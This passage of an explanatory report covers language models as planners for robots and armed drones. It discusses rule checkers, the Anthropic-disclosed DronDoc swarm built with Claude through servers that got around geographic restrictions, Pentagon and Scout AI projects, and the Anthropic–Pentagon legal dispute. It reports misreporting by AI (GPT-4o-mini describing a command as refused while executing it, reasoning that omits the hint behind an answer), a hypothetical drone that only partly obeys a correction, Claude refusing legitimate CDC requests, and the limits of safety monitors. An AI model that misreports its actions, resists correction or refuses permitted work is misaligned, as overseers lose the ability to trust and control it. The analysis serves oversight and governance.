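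A similar rule would have blocked GPT-4o-mini's order to move at 50 per cent speed. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that ordinary software should enforce all such limits. They also recommend a watchdog to cut off endless commands, because in an early run Gemini sent "stop" hundreds of times without finishing its reply. Google DeepMind likewise recommends layers, with a reasoning model for judgements about meaning, conventional controllers for balance and collisions, and safety mechanisms in the hardware.

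Rules about the order of events need a more complex checker. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SELP*, tested one with a simulated drone that had to visit rooms in a building under up to five rules, such as "don't visit the black room before the orange room". A model first translates each instruction into formal logic up to 200 times. Software groups the translations that mean the same thing and keeps the largest group. As the planner writes its plan, the checker gives zero probability to any step from which the drone could no longer obey the rules.

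In one example, the planner gives landmark A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04. Going to A would break a rule, so the checker sets A's probability to zero and rescales the others. B's probability rises to 0.76 (0.19 ÷ 0.25), so the planner will probably choose B.

SELP's plans obeyed the rules 95.2 per cent of the time on 500 tasks in building layouts absent from the training data, compared with 37.6 per cent for GPT-4 without a checker. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is out of date. The comparison also overstates the checker's contribution, because the researchers trained SELP's planner on about 37,000 example plans and gave GPT-4 three examples.

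The same trained planner without the checker, which is a fairer comparison, scored 80.8 per cent. The checker therefore cut rule-breaking plans from 19.2 to 4.8 per cent. Another system, which let GPT-4 retry whenever a checker found a violation, reached 84.4 per cent. It took an average of 28.1 seconds to plan, compared with 2.2 for GPT-4 alone and 6.4 for SELP.

Some of the remaining failures probably came from mistranslated rules, which a checker enforces as strictly as correct ones. Wu and colleagues report that SELP translated instructions into logic correctly 98 per cent of the time. If that figure applies to each rule and a task has three rules, about 6 per cent of tasks would contain at least one wrong rule (1 − 0.98³).

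Blocking or changing a command can create new problems. The checker in PEACE lowers any altitude above its limit. Suppose the limit is 50 metres and the plan is to climb to 60 metres and fly over a 55-metre mast. The checker changes the climb to 50 metres, and the next command sends the drone forward into the mast unless other software avoids obstacles. Rejecting the whole plan would be safer.

A second language model could in principle judge hazards that fixed rules don't cover, but it may share the planner's weaknesses. In *EMBGuard* (2026), people scored 85.6 on recognising whether a scene was potentially risky, and GPT-5.1 scored 55.5. Two small models the researchers built as safety checkers each scored 50.5.

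### An allowed action based on a false description

A checker can only test a command against the data it has, which may be wrong. Bajrami and colleagues added errors of up to 0.1 metres to their distance readings. In three of the 61 violations by the three cloud models, the sensor showed the person at a permitted distance when they were actually too close. A checker using the same reading would have allowed those movements. Increasing the one-metre limit to 1.1 metres would cover errors of up to 0.1 metres.

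Safety margins cannot correct for a mislabeled object. Suppose there are two radio towers near the drone, and the camera software labels the southern one as the northern one. The model plans a flight to the wrong tower. The checker approves each command because every point lies inside the boundary, the altitude is legal and the battery is full. The drone takes four sharp pictures and lands, and the planner reports that the inspection is complete. The engineer may then miss a crack in the northern tower.

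An armed robot's checker would likewise approve a shot at a tractor inside the permitted area if the tractor had been mislabelled as an armoured vehicle. Zhang and colleagues warn that hostile input can also mislead a planner.

Better enforcement of fixed rules cannot prevent errors in which a permitted action is based on a false description. Suppose 50 of 1,000 planned actions are wrong, 40 because they break a fixed rule and ten because they rely on false descriptions. A perfect checker blocks the 40 but lets the other ten go ahead because the rules permit them.

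Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands and requests human help when it is uncertain. But the model may have no reason to ask if the scene description labels the wrong tower as the northern one without indicating any uncertainty. A check against separate information, such as a surveyed map of the towers, could expose the conflict. A person who reads only the plan could not detect the error, because "fly to the northern tower" matches the engineer's order.

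The plan is still valuable evidence afterwards. Uysal and colleagues' system logs the plan, the model's stated reasons and the result of each command, so an investigator could establish where the drone was sent. The investigator would also need the camera images and their labels to learn why it went to the wrong tower. The model's own explanation is weaker evidence, since GPT-4o-mini's output described a command as refused while the model was carrying it out.

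## Language models in armed drone projects

The planners in those laboratory tests controlled unarmed machines. In 2026, language models also appeared in projects to build armed drones, in three roles. A model can write a weapon's software before the flight, translate a commander's order into tasks for a group of vehicles, or run on the drone and choose whether to attack. A Russian project used Claude to write its code and included a smaller model to make choices on board. A Pentagon contest and the Californian company Scout AI have focused on translating orders.

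### A drone swarm written with Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that a small group in Russia had used Claude to write software for an autonomous swarm of first-person-view attack drones. The developers called the project DronDoc or Serafim. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), they began in mid-May and worked in Claude Code, a tool that writes and tests programs and saves them in the user's files. They routed their traffic through rented servers to get around Anthropic's geographic restrictions.

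Claude wrote code for much of the control architecture. Some of it let the drones share information and keep cooperating when parts of the swarm failed. Other parts steered a drone into its target by camera or located enemy drone operators. The developers also trained a vision classifier on Ukrainian combat footage to sort targets into "enemy" and "friendly". One of its target classes was "person", but Anthropic mentions no class for civilians. If there was none, the software could only classify a farmer as enemy or friendly, or fail to classify the farmer. The training footage probably contained few farmers.

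The project's developers loaded their code onto circuit boards, set up small computers and linked a simulation over a radio-style mesh network. Anthropic reports no flight, but that is only modest evidence that none took place, because Anthropic saw little beyond what the developers did with Claude. It did learn of a field test in another case, in which a group in Yemen fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to find out why it had failed. The drone developers might well have done the same after a crash.

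Anthropic could not verify the developers' claim that Russia's Defence Ministry and two state-backed technology funds had paid for the work. It judged the developers to be freelancers with ties to a regional university, and eight of their nine accounts contained only ordinary freelance work. A ministry contract would make it much more likely that the army meant to use the drones. The public evidence for the project comes from Anthropic, which has not published the code.

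It is also unclear how much difference Claude made. Anthropic writes that the groups in its weapons cases already had expertise and access to hardware. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said that a year earlier the models "just wouldn't be as good" at improving a drone or a missile's software, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). That is plausible, but it does not establish how much time Claude saved this team.

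A language model that writes a drone's software finishes its work before launch, so jamming cannot affect it. Banning the developers after the code is written cannot affect it either. When Anthropic closed their accounts, they already had the finished code. Any mistake in that code would be on every drone, so sending more drones would not protect against it.

### The choice to attack, observe or return

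DronDoc's design also put a small language model on board to choose between attacking, observing and returning to base. The model would presumably receive a description of the scene from the vision software, as laboratory planners do. If it chose to attack, separate terminal guidance software would carry out the attack.

Anthropic's account is ambiguous about which part of the system orders the explosion. Anthropic first assigns the "call to detonate" to the terminal guidance software, then writes that "the onboard model" could select targets and issue detonation commands with no human in the loop. If the language model only starts an attack, the guidance software might still abandon it when the target disappears, but if the language model also controls detonation, one bad output could be enough to kill someone.

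The three options are not equally easy to reverse. A drone that observes can choose again a moment later, while a drone that attacks cannot. Suppose the model chooses every two seconds during a ten-minute flight, and each time has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly choosing to attack. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack over the 300 choices is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.26, or 26 per cent.

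An error rate that looks tiny in a test of single decisions can be far too high for a drone that waits over a road, because the drone makes many decisions while it waits.

In *The Controllability Trap*, a proposal for governing military AI agents, Sahoo (2026) suggests a limit on actions that are hard to undo. Each action has a score from 0 to 1, and the software must stop and ask a person once the total reaches a limit the commander has set. This could catch a series of small steps that together commit a drone to an attack. To cover the explosion itself, the rule would have to require a person to approve every attack, a step that DronDoc's developers left out.

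A language model could be useful here because it could weigh a message from another drone, a low battery and an unexpected vehicle together, even if no programmer had foreseen that combination. But choosing among three behaviours hardly requires language. An inspector can read a rule such as "return if the battery falls below a third" but has to infer a model's behaviour from tests. Small local models also tended to break more rules than large ones in the laboratory.

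### The Pentagon's contest for voice-directed swarms

On 13 January 2026, the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that turns spoken or typed orders into instructions for a group of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. Most drones need at least one trained operator each, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). Spoken orders would let an ordinary soldier direct several drones while keeping both hands on a weapon. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose group helped launch the contest, said that people should be able to command in plain language instead of "clicking through menus". He added that the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always understand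 what the system is doing and why.

The contest has five phases, starting with software and moving on to real vehicles. Later phases cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and then "launch to termination" (Manson, *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*). "Termination" could mean the end of a mission or the destruction of a target. The six-month contest should have ended around August, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published any results.

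Some defence officials told Manson that generative AI should only translate orders and should not control the drones' behaviour. In one successful bid, OpenAI's technology would convert commanders' instructions into digital ones but would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. ThePrint's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026) reports that Anthropic's unsuccessful bid would have used Claude to translate orders and coordinate the fleet, with a person able to monitor and stop the system. That person would be on the loop, and jamming could prevent them from monitoring or intervening. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google was among the successful bidders but withdrew in February after an internal ethics review.

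Translating orders is hard to separate from making decisions. One of the contest's sample orders tells vehicles to hold position "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Somebody or something has to define a threat and decide what the vehicles should do when one crosses. If the language model fills these gaps with "any vehicle" and "attack it", it has done much of the target selection while officially only translating. The software could instead make the commander pick from a list of approved threats and responses. That would keep the decision with a person but bring back the menus Donovan wants to get rid of.

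Sahoo argues that older automation did not have this weakness, because a drone that follows waypoints "cannot misinterpret an instruction". This is a little unfair to the new systems, since a tired operator can type the wrong waypoint. But a language model adds another point where an instruction's meaning can change, and an enemy might influence the model by planting false information.

To measure the problem, Sahoo proposes that operators write down what each test order means before a model interprets it, while testers supply misleading information. The score is

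alignment = 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) ÷ n,

where each d runs from 0, if the model's interpretation matches the intended meaning, to 1, if it is completely different. The average can hide the errors that matter most. A model that understands 99 orders perfectly and sends the hundredth attack against its own side still scores 0.99. A military test would need a separate limit on dangerous misreadings.

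### Scout AI's attack on a blue truck

Scout AI (2026) released its demonstration on 18 February and described it as a live operation on real hardware without scripted or manual control. A commander ordered the company's software, Fury, to send one ground vehicle to a checkpoint, launch a two-drone strike and destroy a blue truck 500 metres east of the airfield. Flaherty's *Swarm control* reports that Fury wrote a plan and submitted it for approval before carrying it out. Fury then gave each vehicle its own task in ordinary words and adjusted the plan as new information arrived, while the existing flight controllers still flew the drones.

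The ground vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones. One of them exploded against the truck, an unarmed test vehicle, "without real-time human intervention", according to TechSpot. The recorded approval therefore came at the planning stage, before a drone had found the truck. Flaherty writes that an operator remained "in the loop for supervision". If the operator could still stop the drones, the operator was on the loop during the attack.

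Approving a plan is useful only if the plan shows how the software interpreted the order. Suppose the order is to go "500 metres east of the airfield", and the airfield has a 2-kilometre runway running from west to east. The phrase could mean 500 metres east of the runway's centre, which is still on the runway, or 500 metres east of its eastern end, which is a kilometre further east. A plan that repeats the phrase doesn't show which point the software chose. A mark on a map would, and the commander could correct a mistake before the vehicles moved.

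Given the right point on the map, the drones must still find the right truck. The published descriptions do not mention a second blue truck, decoys, people near the target, jamming, or how many attempts Scout AI made. As with the Swedish trial, one success is weak evidence of reliability, and it does not show what the software would do if it found two trucks or none.

Fury also assesses the damage at the end of a mission and, according to NextGen Defense, writes a report for the commander. If a drone hit the wrong truck, that report could repeat the mistake and record the order as complete. An image from a separate drone would be better evidence.

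A Pentagon experiment called Swarm Forge, held on 8 January, shows how publicity can obscure who chose a target. A lead drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the lead drone would "identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. Both statements can be true if the lead drone only located what the operator had chosen, but a viewer of the video would not know that.

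Colby Adcock, Scout AI's chief executive, argues that Fury "keeps the human at the center" and can adapt where older systems follow fixed scripts. The claim about adaptability is more convincing. Whether the human stays at the center depends on where the company puts the approval step, and a customer in a hurry could ask to have it removed. According to OODA Loop, Scout AI raised $100 million in a funding round announced in April and plans to use its model first for logistics and soon for autonomous weapons.

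### Jamming and the place where the model runs

A language model's size affects where it can run. If each parameter (a number that training adjusts) takes one byte, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 100 gigabytes of memory, and one with 3 billion needs about 3 gigabytes. The larger model usually runs on a server, while the smaller one can fit on a drone. Fury's main model has more than 100 billion parameters. Anthropic calls DronDoc's onboard model small but doesn't give its size.

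The place where the model runs determines what a jammer can interrupt.

| Where the model runs | If it loses contact with the commander | If it loses contact with the drones |
|---|---|---|
| Distant server | It receives no corrections and works from the last order | The drones keep their last tasks or follow their lost-link settings |
| Lead vehicle near the drones | It can keep planning attacks that the commander cannot stop | The same, although short links may be harder to jam |
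| Every drone | Each drone can keep choosing whether to attack | This cannot happen, but the drones may lose contact with one another |

Running a model on every drone gives the most protection against jamming but leaves people the least control. It also changes what a drone does when it loses its link. DronDoc's model would choose a response during the flight, perhaps a different one each time, instead of following a setting fixed beforehand, so an investigator could not simply look up the setting and ask who chose it.

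The Pentagon's guidance addresses part of this problem. It requires the orchestrator to work with intermittent links and says the software may eventually have to run without the cloud. The system must also show operators what they can really control, "preventing false assumptions of control". A map that shows a drone's last reported position as current would not meet this requirement, because a drone flying at 20 metres a second could be 800 metres from that position after 40 seconds.

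Sahoo's proposal goes further, in that a drone that misses a scheduled check-in may take only actions it can undo until contact returns, which would rule out an attack. But the check-ins in Sahoo's example are 15 minutes apart, and a drone flying at 20 metres a second can cover 18 kilometres in that time. An attack drone would need to check in every few seconds, which would again let a jammer prevent attacks.

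A good link does not guarantee control either. In an invented scenario, Sahoo describes eight surveillance drones that receive false evidence of a valuable target. The commander tells them to ignore it. One acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. Sahoo measures this as

correction impact = actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change,

which is 0.4 here. The scenario is not evidence that military models behave this way, but the measure would be useful in trials, because a written reply of "understood" is no proof that a drone has changed course. It is easiest to apply when the order has an obvious result. If the commander orders a drone to turn back, anyone can see whether it does.

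### What a log of reasons can explain

AI Spectrum India says the Pentagon contest seeks "logged, auditable commands", although the official announcement does not mention logs. Some laboratory planners already log the plan and the commands. A log could also include the commander's original words and who approved the attack. Scout AI's engineers store spoken notes from the field alongside video and vehicle data from the same moment.

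The model's stated reasons are less reliable, because they can be plausible without describing what caused its choice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, but an investigator could not assume so. A drone's log might give "enemy vehicle approaching" as the reason for an attack when the deciding factor was a misleading message from another drone.

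Replaying the decision would be a better test. Investigators could give a copy of the model the same inputs many times, then remove the other drone's message and repeat the runs. If the model's output was to attack in 90 of 100 runs with the message and 20 of 100 without it, the message clearly mattered, regardless of the reason recorded in the log. The test requires the original inputs, the model version and its settings. A small onboard model is easy to copy before launch, but a company may change or retire a model that runs on its servers. The inputs are harder to preserve on a single-use drone.

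The most revealing record of the people who built DronDoc is probably their work with Claude. It shows that they prepared a target class for people and repeatedly used one point in Donetsk region for demonstration strikes. Prosecutors trying to establish intent would learn more from this record than from a drone's explanation of its last choice. But developers who run a model on their own computers leave no such record with an AI company. One Chinese group described in Anthropic's report was building software to choose targets for electronic warfare and already ran its own model alongside Claude.

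## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic could ban DronDoc's developers because it could see what they did with Claude and close their accounts. It can do neither with the copies of Claude that the US military runs, so it relied on limits in a contract. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop those limits. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon excluded it as a security risk.

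### From the contract to the courts

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

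That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Hegseth said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

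The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation of 3 March was narrower and excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems. On the morning of 4 March, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

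The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and the court found no basis for believing Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

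In September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk. The same judges had refused in April to suspend the exclusion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they weighed financial harm to one company against court interference in military purchasing during an active conflict.

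On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the head of the department "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) considered a rehearing likely, but the court had announced no decision by late November.

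Neither court had to decide whether Claude was fit to control a weapon.

### Whether the models were reliable enough

Anthropic's limit on weapons was narrower than much of the argument about it suggested. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei called partially autonomous weapons "like those used today in Ukraine" vital to the defence of democracy and said that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical. Anthropic had also submitted a bid in the Pentagon's swarm contest to coordinate drones that a person could stop.

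Amodei objected that current models are "simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets with no human involved. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them, and says it did not accept. Anthropic does not appear to have published a test of Claude in that role. His claim is believable because laboratory planners have broken rules or acted on false descriptions of a scene, though they controlled unarmed machines and many were smaller or older models.

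The Pentagon hardly disputed the technical point. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at the February meeting, and Michael's memo justifying the designation described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". At the appeal hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If unpredictability is a reason to distrust a model's supplier, it is at least as good a reason to keep the model out of autonomous weapons.

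An objection based on reliability should also lapse if the models become reliable. A model that picks the wrong target once in 50 attempts this year might do so once in 5,000 in two years, and a flat ban would treat both cases the same. A contract could instead set an error rate that a model must meet in realistic trials before anyone uses it this way. The parties would still have to agree on who runs the trials and who decides whether the result is good enough.

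### Who has the authority to decide

The Pentagon's best argument, which concerns that last decision, is that voters can remove a government that fights badly or unlawfully but not a software company's chief executive. After the April ruling, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

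There is also a practical argument against letting suppliers forbid lawful uses. A weapon contains parts from many suppliers, and if each wrote its own restrictions, a commander would have to know all of their terms and guess how each supplier would interpret them. "Lethal autonomous warfare" is especially hard to interpret because states still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California decision gave too little weight to this uncertainty.

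Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its usage limits. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, so calling a supplier would be useless in that kind of emergency. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits, but requiring a call for an exception could give the company such a role in practice.

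The government first alleged that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but it backed away from this because Anthropic cannot access or alter a model once the military has it. It also feared that Anthropic might train its own "moral and policy judgments" into a model before delivering it. Hidden training is harder to rule out. If a model misbehaved once in 10,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests would miss the fault about 90 per cent of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). This limit on testing applies to every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as its remaining argument.

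Anthropic's best reply is that refusing to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe doesn't limit the Pentagon's authority, because the Pentagon can still build any autonomous weapon the law permits with another company's model. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it move to another supplier. This reply would fail if Claude were the only model good enough for a job, since a refusal would then amount to the veto that Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking. But Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

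Both positions can therefore be right, because the government can set weapons policy and drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and the supplier can decline the work. The lawsuits are about what the government may do to the supplier beyond dropping it.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, and published parts of the text in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). One of OpenAI's "red lines" is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract is looser. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Because the US directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack, this clause may forbid very little by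 itself.

OpenAI says that later changes in law or policy cannot loosen the agreement, because it refers to the rules as they stood at signing. The sentence on testing cites the directive by its date, January 2023, but the sentence on human control has no date, so the Pentagon could argue that it refers to whatever policy is in force.

OpenAI relies more on restricting where its models run. It keeps them in the cloud and will not put them on "edge devices" such as a drone's own computer. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, and that its models therefore cannot power one.

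This is correct for the end of an attack under jamming, because a remote model cannot steer a drone that has lost its link. But the model can choose a target much earlier. Suppose a cloud model receives images of 300 vehicles and a list of permitted target types. It picks 12 vehicles and writes a mission file for each, giving its position and appearance. Another program loads the files onto 12 drones without anyone reading them. The drones lose their links on the way, find the vehicles with their own computer vision and attack.

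The language model in this example ran only in the data centre and selected every target. The whole system would probably fit the Geneva description of an autonomous weapon, because that description covers combinations of components. Jamming would not prevent the attack, but it would stop anyone from correcting the model's mistakes.

Cloud-only deployment limits where a model can run but does not prevent it from choosing whom to attack. While the link works, a remote model can even give a drone a new target, because a three-second reply is fast enough for that. In the Pentagon's swarm contest, the terms of the bid, not the model's location, keep OpenAI's technology away from targeting.

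Cloud deployment lets OpenAI monitor military use and intervene. The company runs a "safety stack", software around the model that includes classifiers to detect forbidden uses, and some of its engineers and researchers have security clearances to work with the government. Anthropic had much less ability to monitor or intervene. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also built its limits into its models, but the California court found that the limits were "purely contractual" and that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude. OpenAI therefore appears to have more practical power to interrupt a military user than Anthropic had. The Pentagon accepted this arrangement with OpenAI, which had agreed to "all lawful purposes".

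But classifiers can inspect only a request and the model's answer, not what happens to the answer afterwards. "Rank these vehicles by military value" looks the same whether an analyst will review the list or a program will send it straight to a drone. A request every second throughout the night might reveal that a program is sending them, and a cleared engineer could ask about it. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone does, because the work is classified. A leaked memo attributed to Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater", but he runs a competing company, which lost the Pentagon as a customer on the day the memo was written.

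### Contracts, technical limits and law

The two companies' arrangements, and the law behind them, differ in who can detect a forbidden use and what that person can then do.

| Safeguard | Who can check it | Who can change it | What can happen after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract limit on a model the military runs | The military; the supplier sees no requests | Both parties, by agreement | The supplier can sue or end the contract, but cannot switch the model off |
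| Supplier's filters in the cloud | The supplier, for requests and answers only | The supplier, if the contract lets it keep control | The supplier can block requests or withdraw access |
| Refusals trained into the model | Supplier and military, by testing | The supplier, by training a new model | The model refuses, or the user rewords the request |
| Law and military policy | Military lawyers and inspectors, Congress and courts, if they can see the records | Congress for statutes; the Pentagon for its own policy | Discipline, prosecution or a change of policy, if the breach comes to light |

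Contract limits are the hardest for a supplier to check. A supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model has to ask questions to find out whether the customer is keeping its promise. An Anthropic executive, talking to another software vendor, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and Michael used the remark as evidence that Anthropic was hostile. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection.

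Technical limits act faster but can stop legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A similar refusal on a battlefield could lead to deaths.

Law applies to every supplier and remains in force when a contract ends. It is also the only one of these safeguards that can offer victims any remedy. A family whose relatives die in a wrongful strike is not a party to OpenAI's or Anthropic's contract, and ending either contract would not compensate them or establish who approved the attack. But the Pentagon sets much of the relevant policy and can change it without asking Congress.

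Supplier restrictions can fill some of that gap. The supplier often knows a model's weaknesses first, and it can refuse a use years before legislators agree on a rule. But if four of five capable companies refuse, the Pentagon can still buy from the fifth. Companies can also abandon their limits under commercial pressure, and Anthropic gave up most of its own during the negotiations. If the Washington ruling stands, the next supplier to insist on a limit could lose every Pentagon contract it has, along with its sales to other contractors for Pentagon work.

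## The Geneva talks and US Directive 3000.09

OpenAI's contract leaves human control of weapons largely to US law and Pentagon policy. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which binds only the US military. In Geneva, government experts have written a text for all 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but it isn't binding yet. Both documents place most human duties before launch. That suits a weapon that may lose its communications link, but nobody can make up for poor preparation after the link is lost.

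### The version in force

The latest public version of the directive dates from 25 January 2023. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to current policy.

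Congress could also change the rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate defence bill with new rules for autonomous weapons and a more limited House version that would require the Pentagon to update the directive. Neither was certain to pass. A statute would be harder to loosen than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite on its own.

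### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A defence official told NOTUS in June 2026 that the directive keeps a human in the loop (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Horowitz had already complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that officials and world leaders often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist.

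The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A person can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. A commander who sends a drone to search an empty desert for ten minutes may make every important decision before launch, but using the same drone over a town would require much more judgement.

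This flexibility lets one rule cover both a ship's missile defences and a small ground robot. But the rule sets no minimum level of human involvement, so an official who wants to field a weapon can argue that very little is appropriate. The directive is more specific about the operator's controls, which must be easy for a trained person to understand, show what the system is doing, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. On a robot controlled by radio, showing the system's status and switching its functions both depend on the radio link.

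### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research before development and the head of acquisition before fielding. They check the provisions for human judgement, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the testing, and the legal review.

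The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive itself, exempts several kinds of weapon from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment rather than people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment
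- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment

A Ukrainian-style drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked would be exempt under the first of these. A supervised ground robot that automatically shot down drones attacking it would also be exempt, but the same robot would need the review if it picked out soldiers by itself. The tracked vehicle beside the country road would need the review too, because its operator can switch it to a mode in which it fires unless she cancels. A single autonomous mode is enough to require the review, even if crews rarely use it.

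The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones, so it probably excludes an attack drone that a pilot controls through a fibre-optic cable. It also does not cover software that is not part of a weapon system, which could exclude a remote model that chooses targets and passes them to drones. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole chain from sensor to attack as a weapon system. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions.

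The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The separate duties to test the weapon and examine its legality remain. But a commander who needs a weapon urgently will probably want the tests done quickly too.

Outsiders cannot judge how strict the reviewers are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not identify any weapons that had gone through the review process. In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a spokesperson had said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo review. Either the United States was not developing autonomous weapons or the directive's exemptions covered all those it had.

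### Testing against an opponent who adapts

The directive requires weapons to work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This is much more demanding than a trial with fixed decoys. Suppose a drone ignores 95 of 100 decoys in its first trial. The opposing team studies the five that fooled it, builds 100 more like them, and the drone ignores only 40 in the next trial. The second result better predicts how the drone would perform in war, because an enemy would also copy the decoys that worked.

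In a letter to the Pentagon about the rushed update, Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned that an accident with an autonomous weapon could lead an ally to close its bases or airspace to American forces. That would give an adversary a reason to cause such an accident, as well as to protect its own equipment. Testers would therefore need some opponents who try to make the weapon miss and others who try to make it hit the wrong object.

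The directive requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" and designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". It assigns an official to oversee minimum thresholds for reliability but does not give numbers for them. Different weapons need different thresholds, since a mistake by a system that shoots at incoming missiles over the sea is less likely to kill civilians than a mistake by a drone over a road. But without a published number, neither Congress nor a victim's family can establish whether a weapon met its standard.

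### After communications fail

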